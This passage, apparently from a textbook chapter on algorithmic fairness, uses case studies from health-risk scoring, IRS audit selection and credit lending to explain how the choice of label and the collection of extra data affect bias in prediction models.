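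| Label | Share of all costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also cut the share of total costs that the group captured by about a quarter, from 16.5% to 12.1%. Whether that drop matters depends on the goal. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care. The chronic-conditions model captured almost as large a share of avoidable costs as the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%), so a hospital that wanted to prevent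 emergencies would lose very little by predicting health. Predicting avoidable cost instead of total cost would both capture more avoidable costs and raise the share of Black patients in the top group.

Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they saw each referred patient's records and could use their own judgement. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of the algorithm's scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within the same bands would have raised the share to 26.9%, and ignoring the original scores in favour of predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%. These comparisons leave out administrative factors that also affected enrolment, so they don't isolate the doctors' judgement perfectly.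 But a firm that relies on human review to offset a bad label should check whether the reviewers' decisions differ much from the scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, variables and training process the same, but changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

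The result is impressive for a change to one component, but the measure of success favoured the new index. The manufacturer counted chronic conditions, and the index included a measure of health, so some of the improvement was almost automatic. Blood tests would have been a more independent check on the new scores, as they were on the old ones. The article presents the index as a first step towards a revised product, so the 84% comes from a test on past data and does not measure patients' later care.

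### Tax audits: how likely or how much

The health experiment changed the label but did not compare that change with a fairness constraint, a limit on group differences imposed during training. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, using data from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. They wanted to know why people with low incomes were audited so often. In 2014 the lowest earners faced a higher audit rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million, even though people with higher incomes misreported more often and by larger amounts.

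The researchers used about 71,900 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Random selection matters because ordinary audits reveal the true tax owed only for people the IRS already suspected. The researchers trained their models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest, then scaled the results up to the whole population. Each model ranked taxpayers, and the top 0.644%, about 1.1 million people a year, faced an audit.

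Their classifiers predicted whether someone had understated their tax by more than $200, and their regression models predicted the amount. They divided taxpayers into ten equal income groups for the fairness constraints. The true positive rate here is the share of misreporting taxpayers whom the model selects for audit.

| Model | Revenue, $ billion | Audits of compliant taxpayers | Cost of audits, $ billion |
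|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest classifier | 3.05 | 3.5% | 0.08 |
| The same, with statistical parity | 2.75 | 8.0% | 0.07 |
| The same, with equal true positive rates | 0.69 | 12.4% | 0.15 |
| The same, with equalized odds | 0.53 | 13.6% | 0.15 |
| Random forest regression | 10.22 | 23.3% | 0.50 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. As a classifier it was very accurate, but it mostly selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes for audit, and nobody from the top fifth. The constraints for equal true positive rates and equalized odds moved some audits to people with higher incomes, but revenue collapsed. The constrained models still selected fewer people at the very top than a list based on the true amounts owed.

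The constraints did not even produce the equality they specified, because the software applied them to the model's predictions for all taxpayers, while only the small fraction with the highest scores were audited. A model can satisfy a constraint across a whole population and violate it among the people the firm acts on. Some of the lost revenue may also be due to a difference in training, since the researchers resampled the data for the constrained models but used statistical weights for the unconstrained one. Even so, none of the constraints made a $20,000 misreport count for more than a $300 one.

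Regression raised more than three times as much money as the unconstrained classifier. It also moved audits towards high earners, without any constraint requiring this. As in the example of the two taxpayers, the expected amount is the chance of a misreport multiplied by its average size. High earners' misreports are larger but harder to predict, so few high earners have a predicted chance of misreporting near 100%. A classifier therefore selects people whose small errors are almost certain instead. Black, Elzayn and colleagues describe this as a hidden way in which unequal uncertainty affects who gets selected.

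With the regression model, 23.3% of audits went to compliant taxpayers, compared with 3.5% with the classifier. Out of 1.1 million audits, about 262,000 people instead of 39,000 would go through a stressful process for no reason. Audit costs rose from $0.08 billion to $0.50 billion. Net revenue still rose from $2.97 billion to $9.72 billion, but that figure doesn't include the extra burden on honest taxpayers.

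Comparing regression only with the random forest classifier also overstates the benefit of regression. A simpler classifier, similar to the method the IRS has historically used, raised $6.07 billion, and its audit rates rose roughly with income. The more flexible random forest raised less money because it was better at finding people who had misreported something. A firm risks the same result if it upgrades to a more powerful model before checking that the model's label matches the goal.

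The researchers also tried constraining the final selection so that audit rates could not fall as income rose. This cost only $50 million in revenue, but every income decile from the fourth up had the same audit rate. The selected taxpayers overlapped by only 1% with the list based on true amounts, compared with 23% under regression.

### When the budget is a sum of money

These results assume that the IRS can carry out a fixed number of audits regardless of cost. Black, Elzayn and colleagues repeated the exercise with a fixed budget of $125 million, their estimate of average annual spending on examiners' time. The IRS usually audits low earners by post, while audits of high earners often require specialist staff and meetings. An audit in the top income tenth could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. When the researchers still ranked people by expected amount, the budget ran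 out after relatively few audits, and regression raised $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for classification.

Ranking people by expected revenue per dollar of audit cost raises the most money from a fixed audit budget. This increased the regression model's revenue to $21.1 billion, but almost all the audits fell on people with low incomes. Using regression no longer prevented this, because auditing them cost little enough to make up for the small amounts they owed.

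The $21.1 billion is probably too high, because the researchers took revenue from research audits, which check a return nearly line by line, and costs from ordinary audits, which usually check only a few items. Postal audits are also cheap partly because of policy. The IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission, so some cases close in its favour without anyone establishing that the taxpayer owed more. One study that Black, Elzayn and colleagues cite found that up to 75% of postal audits of a tax credit for low earners ended in a finding of noncompliance because the taxpayer didn't reply, the mail was undeliverable or the reply was insufficient. A business that ranks cases by return on effort can make the same mistake if the people cheapest to pursue are those least able to object.

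### Which kind of underpayment

The choice of what to count as underpayment can also affect racial gaps. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. Because the IRS does not record race, they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from names and neighbourhood. This gave a range for the disparity, with Black taxpayers audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

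Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low and moderate incomes. By the lower of the two estimates, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues grouped claimants by how much they had underpaid and found that Black claimants had a higher audit rate in every group, so differences in underpayment did not explain the disparity.

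The researchers then simulated different targets using randomly audited returns, holding the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%. They used regression in every case and changed only which dollars counted toward the target.

| Target of the model | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
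| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The government pays refundable credits even when they exceed the tax someone owes. A model that targeted overclaims of these credits closely reproduced the actual gap, and public documents confirm that the main IRS selection program was designed to find such overclaims. Targeting all underpaid tax instead reversed the gap, because Black and non-Black claimants tended to misreport different things. Black claimants more often listed a child who did not meet the legal requirements, perhaps because the rules fit some family arrangements badly. The largest underpayments came from people, disproportionately not Black, who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit.

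When the model targeted total underpayment, however, other claimants were audited at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants. Selecting people by their true underpayment would have produced a smaller ratio of 2.2. A firm that changes a label to close a gap should therefore measure the gap again, because it may reappear in the other direction. The label also explained only part of the original gap, which was about 1.75 percentage points when people were selected by predicted credit overclaims and about 1.1 points when they were selected by *true* overclaims. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that the available variables predict errors less well for Black claimants. For example, birth records for children on Black claimants' returns more often lacked information about the father.

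The change would increase total examination costs nearly tenfold, because audits of claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of the total. Such an audit cost $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. The extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would need trained examiners before it could collect any of that tax.

### What the IRS changed

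In a September 2023 letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) said that its own work validated the general findings on race. It promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits and said it had already adjusted how its risk scores used information about where children live. In *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reported that the division responsible had started 86,521 EITC audits in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before, and had moved staff to other work.

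This cut changed the capacity limit more than the prediction task. If audit rates for both groups of claimants had fallen by 53% from their 2014 levels, the gap would have narrowed from about 2 percentage points to 0.9, but Black claimants would still have faced audits at 2.9 times the rate of other claimants. To change the ratio, the IRS had to change how it selected people. It introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and designed two pilots. One uses machine learning to judge eligibility for credits. The other, which began in August 2024, looks for overstated business expenses on returns that claim credits, and is closer to the change that Elzayn and colleagues recommend. TIGTA found that the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap, so even good pilot results would not show whether it had done enough.

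The IRS also had a problem with how it defined success. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains that the IRS judged its selection system mainly by the share of audits that ended without a change to the return, with a lower share counting as better. Audits in which the taxpayer never replied counted as changes. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were more likely not to reply. Planning that relies on past results can therefore direct audits towards people who don't answer letters, whether or not they owe anything. GAO recommended leaving these audits out of the calculation. The IRS agreed and said in January 2025 that it planned to do so.

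The IRS has since lost resources it would need for costlier audits. Holtzblatt (2026), in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, told a congressional subcommittee that 19% of IRS staff had left by October 2025 and that Congress had withdrawn $53 billion, mostly from enforcement, of the nearly $80 billion it had granted in 2022. The IRS research group that estimates taxpayers' race also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. This isn't direct evidence about race, but it suggests that cheap audits of low earners remain a large part of the IRS's work.

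### Tasks to drop

In both the health and tax cases, a better label existed and the researchers could check it. Some tasks, such as inferring personality from faces, have no such label. To train a model, a developer needs photographs paired with records of character, and the easiest records to get are other people's impressions. A model trained on them learns which faces look trustworthy to people. It may predict those impressions accurately, which could persuade an employer that it can infer personality.

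None of the other interventions can fix such a model. More photographs would give a more precise estimate of the same prejudice. Equal selection rates would spread arbitrary rejections evenly across groups, which might pass a legal test but would not help the applicants or the employer. Better labels, such as sales figures for past employees, would change what the model predicts, but any pattern it found could still reflect age, sex, race, grooming or the quality of the camera.

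Before building a model, a firm can ask what evidence would show that its predictions were wrong. Blood tests contradicted the health algorithm's scores, and an audit can contradict a tax model's predictions. If the only possible evidence is another person's opinion of the same photograph, the firm is measuring opinion and should drop the task or choose one with an observable outcome. For instance, an employer that wants reliable staff could predict attendance from relevant work history, although it would still need to check whether absences reflect illness or caring duties.

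A task can also be unsound when the prediction is accurate but doesn't justify the decision. A patient may be correctly forecast to be expensive even if a nurse can't help them. If the costliest patients have conditions the programme cannot improve, predicting need more accurately will not direct care to those who would benefit. The hospital would then have to return to the causal question it avoided at the start, which is whom the programme helps, and probably run a trial.

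### Can a label be neutral?

Changing the label can exchange one bias for another, because the available labels tend to favour someone. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice for a programme meant partly to save money, and that health has no single correct measure. Their preferred label, a count of recorded conditions, may still understate how sick Black patients were, because medical records list only diagnosed conditions and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients. Similarly, arrests partly reflect where police look for crime.

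Some labels are worse than others, and the difference can sometimes be measured. Laboratory results showed that patients with equal predicted costs were not equally sick. That is evidence against using cost as a measure of need, whatever share of Black patients one thinks the programme should have. A firm that tried several labels and kept the one that produced its preferred group shares would be choosing those shares indirectly, and it should defend them openly.

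The tax case is harder because evidence cannot settle which label to use. If the goal is revenue, a dollar of hidden business income matters as much as a dollar of overclaimed credit, and total underpayment is the better label. Someone who thinks the government has a special duty not to pay benefits to ineligible people could accept every number in the study and still prefer to target credits. Combining labels does not avoid the disagreement, because someone has to set the weights. In an index such as the health manufacturer's, the weights determine how much spending counts relative to illness.

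Analysts should not settle such questions alone. They can train one model for each plausible label and show who each would select and what the organisation would gain and lose. Obermeyer and colleagues did this for three labels with data they already had. The executives responsible for the goal should choose the label and record their reasons. They should also hear from the people affected, who may know what a label misses. For example, taxpayers who never received an audit letter could have explained why failing to reply is a poor measure of guilt.

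Outside pressure may determine what the model is asked to predict before anyone compares the options. A letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), published by the Treasury, states that external emphasis on overpayments influenced how IRS staff set the audit algorithms. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the agency to prioritize credit overclaims over other underpayment. The rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, according to *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026), so the pressure is unlikely to ease.

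Hospitals faced similar pressure when buying algorithms. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used health-risk algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. A hospital that relied on this comparison would have favoured the products that best predicted cost, even though cost was the wrong target.

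## Collecting more or better data

Choosing a better label often means recording something the firm has never recorded, and fixing many other faults in the data also requires new information. "Collecting data" can mean four different things, which address different sources of bias.

| What the firm buys | Source of bias it addresses | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| More people from an under-represented group | Sampling bias | Another lender's repayment records for people in group B |
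| More variables about each person | Differential subgroup validity | Rent payments of applicants with short credit histories |
| Better labels | Label bias | A check of recorded defaults against bank records |
| Outcomes for people the firm used to reject | Sampling bias that the firm's own decisions created | Loans to some applicants just below the cut-off |

More records cannot make up for a missing variable, so a firm that buys the wrong kind of data may see little change in the gap between groups. Sometimes a firm can reduce the gap without buying data. If Black patients' electronic records have more missing values than other patients' records, for example, De-Arteaga and colleagues advise finding the cause and improving how the hospital records data.

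### More people

Facial analysis software quickly became more accurate for a neglected group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited commercial software from three vendors that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It named the vendors and showed that their products made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group.

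The vendors reduced the gap after it became public. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from data, because Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier. More photographs also cannot correct the assumption that gender can be inferred from a face. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that software that does this may inherently exclude transgender people.

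Adding photographs can help a model because each one contains a face to learn from. But a credit file with only one account may contain almost nothing that predicts repayment, so adding a thousand more such files would not help much.

### More variables

The lender declined 110 applicants in group B, of whom 45 would repay. Suppose it can check whether an applicant has paid rent on time, for 10 per applicant. Checking all 110 costs 1,100 and leads the lender to approve 35 of them, of whom 32 repay and 3 default. The new loans earn 3,200 and lose 1,200, so profit rises by 900 after the cost of the checks.

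| | Group B before | Group B after | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 45% | 62.5% | 75% |
| True positive rate | 62.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| False positive rate | 18.75% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 83.3% | 85.6% | 93.3% |

All four gaps narrow because the lender can now better tell good payers from bad ones in group B. If it had instead approved 35 of the declined applicants at random, only about 14 would have repaid, and it would have lost nearly 7,000. The checks remain profitable if each costs less than about 18.

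The example leaves out two difficulties. First, before the lender can use rent payments, it has to know how they relate to loan repayment, so it needs rent histories for some borrowers whose outcomes it has already seen. Second, the lender also declined 200 applicants in group A, 80 of whom would repay. If it offers them the same check, group A's true positive rate may rise too, and some of the gap could return.

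### Choosing whom to check

The lender does not have to check everyone. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, developed a method for a lender with a fixed budget that has to cover both checks and loans. The lender first checks a small random sample of applicants to learn how much a check tends to change its estimates. Then, for a given cut-off, it works out four quantities for each applicant:

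- *q*, the chance that a check would put the applicant above the cut-off
- *e*, the average value of lending to the applicant if that happens
- *μ*, the expected value of lending without a check
- *o*, which is 1 if the applicant would get a loan without a check and 0 otherwise

If the lender checks the applicant with probability *p*, then

expected value = *p* × *q* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × *o* × *μ*

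expected cost = *p* × (cost of check + *q* × cost of loan) + (1 − *p*) × *o* × cost of loan

Both expressions are linear in *p*, so standard optimisation software can quickly find the probabilities that maximise total value within the budget. The lender repeats this for each possible cut-off and keeps the best result. It can also require that loans to a particular group produce at least a certain value.

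Cai and colleagues give an example of a lender with 13 applicants and a budget of $2,000. Each loan costs $400, and checking an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have rich credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750. The other eight have no formal history, and a loan to one of them is worth $500 on average, but a check would reveal which four are worth $1,000 and which four are worth nothing. Without checks, the lender makes five loans to the applicants with rich histories, worth $3,750 in total. If it checks the other eight, it spends $400 on checks and $1,600 on loans to the four good applicants, worth $4,000 in total.

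Checking is the better plan because each check has an expected cost of $250 ($50 for the check plus a 50% chance of a $400 loan) and an expected value of $500, or $2.00 per dollar spent. A loan to someone with a rich history returns $1.88 per dollar. If checks cost more than about $67, the lender would do better without them. The five applicants with rich histories get no loans when the lender uses checks, so selective checking can move a limited budget from one group to another as well as correct mistakes.

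They also tested the method on the German Credit data, a standard dataset of 1,000 people. They wanted to help people who did not own their homes, 60% of whom were creditworthy, compared with 74% of the rest. A check cost $100, a loan cost $1,000 and the budget was $150,000. When they required loans to non-owners to produce $50,000 of value, the best plan without checks was worth $102,000 in total and the best plan with checks was worth $119,000, a gain of 17%.

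That gain depends on favourable assumptions. Before a check, the simulated lender knew nothing about individual non-owners except their group's average, whereas real lenders usually know more. The researchers also counted a repaid loan as worth $1,000 to society and a default as costing only $200. In the running example, a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, so that lender would have to be much more selective after the checks.

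Later work examines how the price and choice of data affect fairness. In the model of *Trading-off price for data quality to achieve fair online allocation* (2023), the decision-maker can pay to learn who belongs to which group, and allocations become less fair as this information becomes more expensive. *FairBED* (2026) builds fairness into the choice of what data to acquire. According to the paper, leaving proxies for group membership out of the final model is not enough. For instance, if the lender uses postcodes to decide which records to buy, it may collect data that are useful only because of what postcodes reveal about group membership.

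### Thin credit files

Evidence from American mortgages suggests that missing information is a large part of the problem in credit. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit reports on 50 million people to test how well a widely used credit score predicted default. They followed rejected mortgage applicants' credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans to get some evidence of how these people handled debt.

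AUC measures the score's accuracy by how reliably it ranked people who defaulted as riskier than people who did not. A perfect score has an AUC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

To see whether a better model would help, Blattner and Nelson trained their own on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables from the credit reports. Separate models for each group and reweighting both had little effect on the gap in accuracy between groups. The contents of the credit files mattered much more, with differences in past defaults, types of account, and the number and age of accounts explaining roughly half of the gap. AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others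 to have only one or two.

They then estimated how mortgage approvals would change if credit scores were equally precise for minority and other applicants. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of other applicants. Equal precision would raise the minority rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap, and nearly half of that increase would come from correcting mistaken rejections. When they instead removed everything lenders knew apart from the credit score, the gap in mistaken rejections widened, so lenders' other information was already helping disadvantaged applicants.

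This is good evidence that more informative data would be valuable, but the simulation assumes that such data exist. Adding records of payday loans, which lenders often don't report to the main credit bureaus, did not narrow the gap in accuracy. Before paying for a new data source, a firm should therefore test on a sample whether it improves predictions for the group it is meant to help.

*AI-BAAM* (2025) used another source, the bank statements of small businesses in Malaysia. Its model, trained only on approved applicants, classified 256 of 264 rejected applicants as high risk and the other 8 as medium risk. The researchers concluded that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody observed whether the rejected businesses would have repaid, so the result mainly shows that the new model's classifications matched the old decisions.

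### Applicants the lender turned away

A lender sees repayment only for the loans it makes, so its decisions determine the data available to train its next model. After one round, the example lender has outcomes for 600 people in group A and 90 in group B. Group B made up 20% of the applicants but only 13% of the outcomes. The lender finds out that 15 of the people it approved in group B defaulted, but not that 45 of those it declined would have repaid. Retraining on these outcomes can therefore correct mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals, and if the lender raises its cut-off, it will see even fewer outcomes.

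Refusals can also affect applicants' later credit records. *FairSense* (2025) describes how someone who is turned down may apply to several other lenders, whose credit checks lower the person's score further. Blattner and Nelson point out that people who can't get credit will later have less information in their credit reports.

Outcomes can be missing for most of the cases in a dataset. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines a public set of 390,644 loan applications from 2012. Lenders issued 53,367 of these loans, so repayment is unknown for the other 86% of applications. Applicants with a recorded credit score below 660 made up 46% of the total, and none of them received a loan. Reweighting the issued loans therefore cannot show how these applicants would have repaid.

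Lenders often try to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. Testing this properly requires knowing what happens when such people receive loans. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data for this, from an online lender that had approved some loans at random. Adding selected rejected applicants to the training data, with outcomes inferred by a model, improved the scores only modestly. The paper also finds that testing reject inference on previously accepted applicants gives misleading results, which casts doubt on much of the earlier evidence for it.

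Kozodoi and colleagues gained more by changing how they evaluated a model. Lenders accept the applicants they consider safest, so testing a model only on accepted applicants makes it look better than it is. The researchers therefore included rejected applicants in the test and repeatedly drew possible outcomes for them, based on prior estimates of their risk. Using this evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. The researchers did not measure the effect on different groups, so it is unclear whether the method would narrow a gap between them.

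Two papers give further reasons for caution about reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. The paper concludes that the data cannot determine the correction that reject inference is supposed to make. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when a lender retrains its model repeatedly, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall falls sharply. Recall is the share of relevant cases the model catches.

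The alternative is to lend to some of the people the model would reject. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that without such exploration, a lender can set its cut-off too high and approve too few people from minority groups. To limit the cost, the paper proposes setting a floor below which the lender never explores and controlling how often it explores above that floor.

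If the example lender lent to 11 of the 110 declined applicants in group B at random, it would expect 4.5 to repay and 6.5 to default, for a loss of 2,150, which is more than the 1,500 it earns from all its existing loans to group B. If it instead chose 11 who each had a 70% chance of repaying, it would expect to lose only 550. Quarter-size loans would cut this to about 140 if profits and losses shrink in proportion to the loan. But the lender would learn less from the cheaper experiment, because it would get no data on good payers whose scores are far below the cut-off.

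### Better labels

Sometimes the firm has data on plenty of people and variables but needs someone to label the records, for instance by judging whether a customer's complaint is justified. *Active learning* helps the firm choose which records to label within its budget. In each round, the model selects the records whose labels would improve it most, people label them, and the model is retrained. Ordinary versions assume that every label is correct.

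Gao and Saar-Tsechansky (2020), in *Cost-Accuracy Aware Adaptive Labeling for Active Learning*, drop that assumption and choose the labeller along with the record. Their method works as follows:

1. Every labeller labels a small set of records whose correct answers are already known.
2. For each new record, the method estimates each labeller's accuracy from how well that person did on similar records.
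3. It measures how uncertain the current model is about the record.
4. It multiplies this uncertainty by a measure of the labeller's value for money, buys the label from the best combination of record and labeller, and retrains the model.
5. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out.

The simpler version of their method measures value for money as

(2 × accuracy − 1) / √cost

On the new measure, a labeller who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, and so is right half the time, scores zero. An older measure divided accuracy by cost, which favours cheap labels even when they are nearly worthless. Suppose one labeller is right 56% of the time and costs 1, while another is right 90% of the time and costs 5. The older measure scores them 0.56 and 0.18, so it ranks the first labeller higher. The new measure scores them 0.12 and 0.36, which reverses the ranking. Its full version also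 accounts for how many labels the firm already has and how accurate they are, because accurate labels tend to matter more early on.

In a test with simulated labellers on the German Credit data, the methods spent similar amounts in very different ways:

| Method | Average cost per label | Labels bought | Share of labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy divided by cost | 1.03 | 195.4 | 59% |
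| Always the most accurate labeller | 4.54 | 45.6 | 92% |
| Gao and Saar-Tsechansky's full method | 3.59 | 57.5 | 85% |

The full method produced the most accurate models on all five datasets with simulated labellers, and on a sixth with real ones. The researchers did not measure differences between groups. If a labeller were less accurate on group B's records, the method could in principle detect this and send those records to another labeller. This would work only if the initial set contained enough people from group B and its answers were unbiased.

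More recent methods have similar limits. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) notes that the records with the most uncertain predictions tend to be mislabelled more often, and that if the method misjudges a labeller's reliability, the errors enter the training data. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) assumes the same error rate for every record, and so assumes there is no label bias.

### When more records make bias worse

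Label bias can also undermine the other data purchases. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Training a model on more readings from the same devices would reinforce the same error. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) tests what happens when a firm keeps buying biased labels.

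The researchers first used census data in which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. They imagined a firm using income as a proxy for a trait such as skill, and assumed that equal shares of men and women truly had that trait. To create the "true" labels, they randomly changed some women's labels from low to high until the rates matched. They trained the model only on the original, biased labels.

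The researchers started with 10 labelled people, five women and five men, and then added 200 more labels one at a time. They compared five ways of choosing the next person to label: random selection, selection by the model's uncertainty, two methods that favoured whichever group the model currently served worse, and *fair active learning*, which weighs uncertainty against the expected improvement in fairness. They repeated the experiment on 10 random splits of the data and evaluated each model against both sets of labels.

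With fair active learning, the model appeared more accurate for women than for men when measured against the biased labels, and the gap shrank as the method acquired more data. Measured against the true labels, the model was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. The biased labels were just as misleading about the gap in true positive rates, which appeared almost closed after about 80 acquisitions. A firm might have stopped there, believing it had succeeded, when the true gap had widened.

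For example, a model that predicted low income for every woman would be right for 90% of women according to the biased labels, but for only about 67% according to the true ones. If the model appears less accurate for men, a firm using a method that favours the worse-served group will buy more records of men.

The second experiment used 1,471 Twitter posts that about ten people each had labelled as offensive or not. Labellers often wrongly flag posts in African American English, so for each post the researchers used the label from the person most biased in this way. They compared these labels with more careful ones from an earlier study. When the researchers acquired labels for the posts the model was least certain about, the gap in accuracy between African American English and other posts appeared to approach zero under the biased labels but grew under the more careful ones. In both experiments,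 this method looked the fairest of the five according to the biased labels and the least fair according to the better ones.

Li and colleagues' experiments show that a firm can't rely on its own fairness measurements to detect when buying data backfires, because those measurements use the same biased labels. The lender should therefore check a sample of group B's recorded defaults before it pays for more repayment records from the same source. The experiments don't show how often buying data backfires in practice, because Li and colleagues designed severe tests, inventing the true labels in the first experiment and deliberately choosing the most biased labellers in the second.

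### Synthetic records

Software can also generate artificial records for an under-represented group, which is cheaper than finding real people. How useful these records are depends on what the firm already knows.

In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Karri and Mallireddy (2025) used a large language model to rewrite short sentences with the gender changed. For example, "The customer said he could pay in cash" would become "The customer said she could pay in cash." The original classifier was 96.7% accurate, with a gap of 7.2% between genders. Adding the rewritten sentences raised accuracy to 99.1% and reduced the gap to 1.9%. Simply swapping the gendered words reduced the gap further, to 0.7%, but lowered accuracy to 95.6%.

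The rewritten sentences helped because the researchers knew that changing the pronoun should not change the correct answer, and the sentences added that knowledge to the training data. The lender has no such knowledge about repayment. If it copied group A's records and relabelled them as group B, it would be assuming that income and past debts predict repayment equally well in both groups, and that assumption may be what is wrong with its model. If it generated new records from its 90 loans to group B, those records would add no information about the 110 people it declined.

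Synthetic records can make a model less sensitive to chance patterns in a small group if the assumptions behind them are sound. They cannot supply a missing rent history, reveal whether a recorded default was really a repaid loan, or show how a rejected applicant would have behaved. Any test of their value should use real people whose data did not go into the generating software.

### Consent, cost and delay

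Collecting new data reduces the privacy of the people it describes, and their informed consent can be hard to obtain. A rent history may reveal a dispute with a landlord or a period of illness, and someone who urgently needs a loan may not feel free to refuse a rent check. The lender could make refusal safer by deciding the application as it would have without the check. It should also keep the records only as long as it needs them.

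Requiring consent can itself distort the data. People with good rent histories have more reason to agree to a check, so those who agree may be better payers than those who don't. Training a model only on people who agree would introduce a new form of sampling bias, but if the lender treats refusal as a bad sign, it will penalise people who value their privacy.

Exploratory loans raise a harder problem, because the borrower bears part of the risk. A default can damage someone's credit record for years, and the lender has deliberately chosen people it considers more likely to default. Smaller loans and lenient repayment terms would limit the harm, but lenient terms might also change who repays, so the lender would learn less about ordinary loans.

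The options also differ in how long they take. A rent check might take days and relabelling a few weeks, but loan outcomes are known only after the loans have had time to succeed or fail. Blattner and Nelson tracked defaults for 24 months after each application. If the lender used the same period and started making exploratory loans in January 2027, it would have the first full results in January 2029. Until then, it would have to judge every new application using a model trained on the data it already has.

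## Changing how the model learns

While the lender waits for better data, it can train its model differently on the records it already has. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. For the lender, that average is

average loss = 0.8 × (loss in group A) + 0.2 × (loss in group B)

Training will therefore accept an increase of almost 4 points in group B's loss to reduce group A's by 1 point.

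De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend modifying the algorithm for two sources of bias: an objective that optimizes average performance, and variables that predict differently across groups. In both cases, the records may contain useful information that ordinary training ignores. Suppose 100 loan applicants have paid a bill late. Of the 80 in group A, 48 would repay a loan (60%). Most of the 20 in group B have irregular wages, and 18 of the 20 would repay (90%). A model that treats the groups alike estimates a repayment rate of 66%, below the lender's break-even point of 80%, so the lender refuses all 100. Approving only the 20 in group B would earn the lender 1,000.

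### Reweighting

The simplest change is to make some records count more than others. A widely used formula makes group membership and repayment statistically unrelated in the weighted data. A record from group *a* with outcome *y* gets the weight

*w*(*a*, *y*) = P(*a*) × P(*y*) / P(*a*, *y*)

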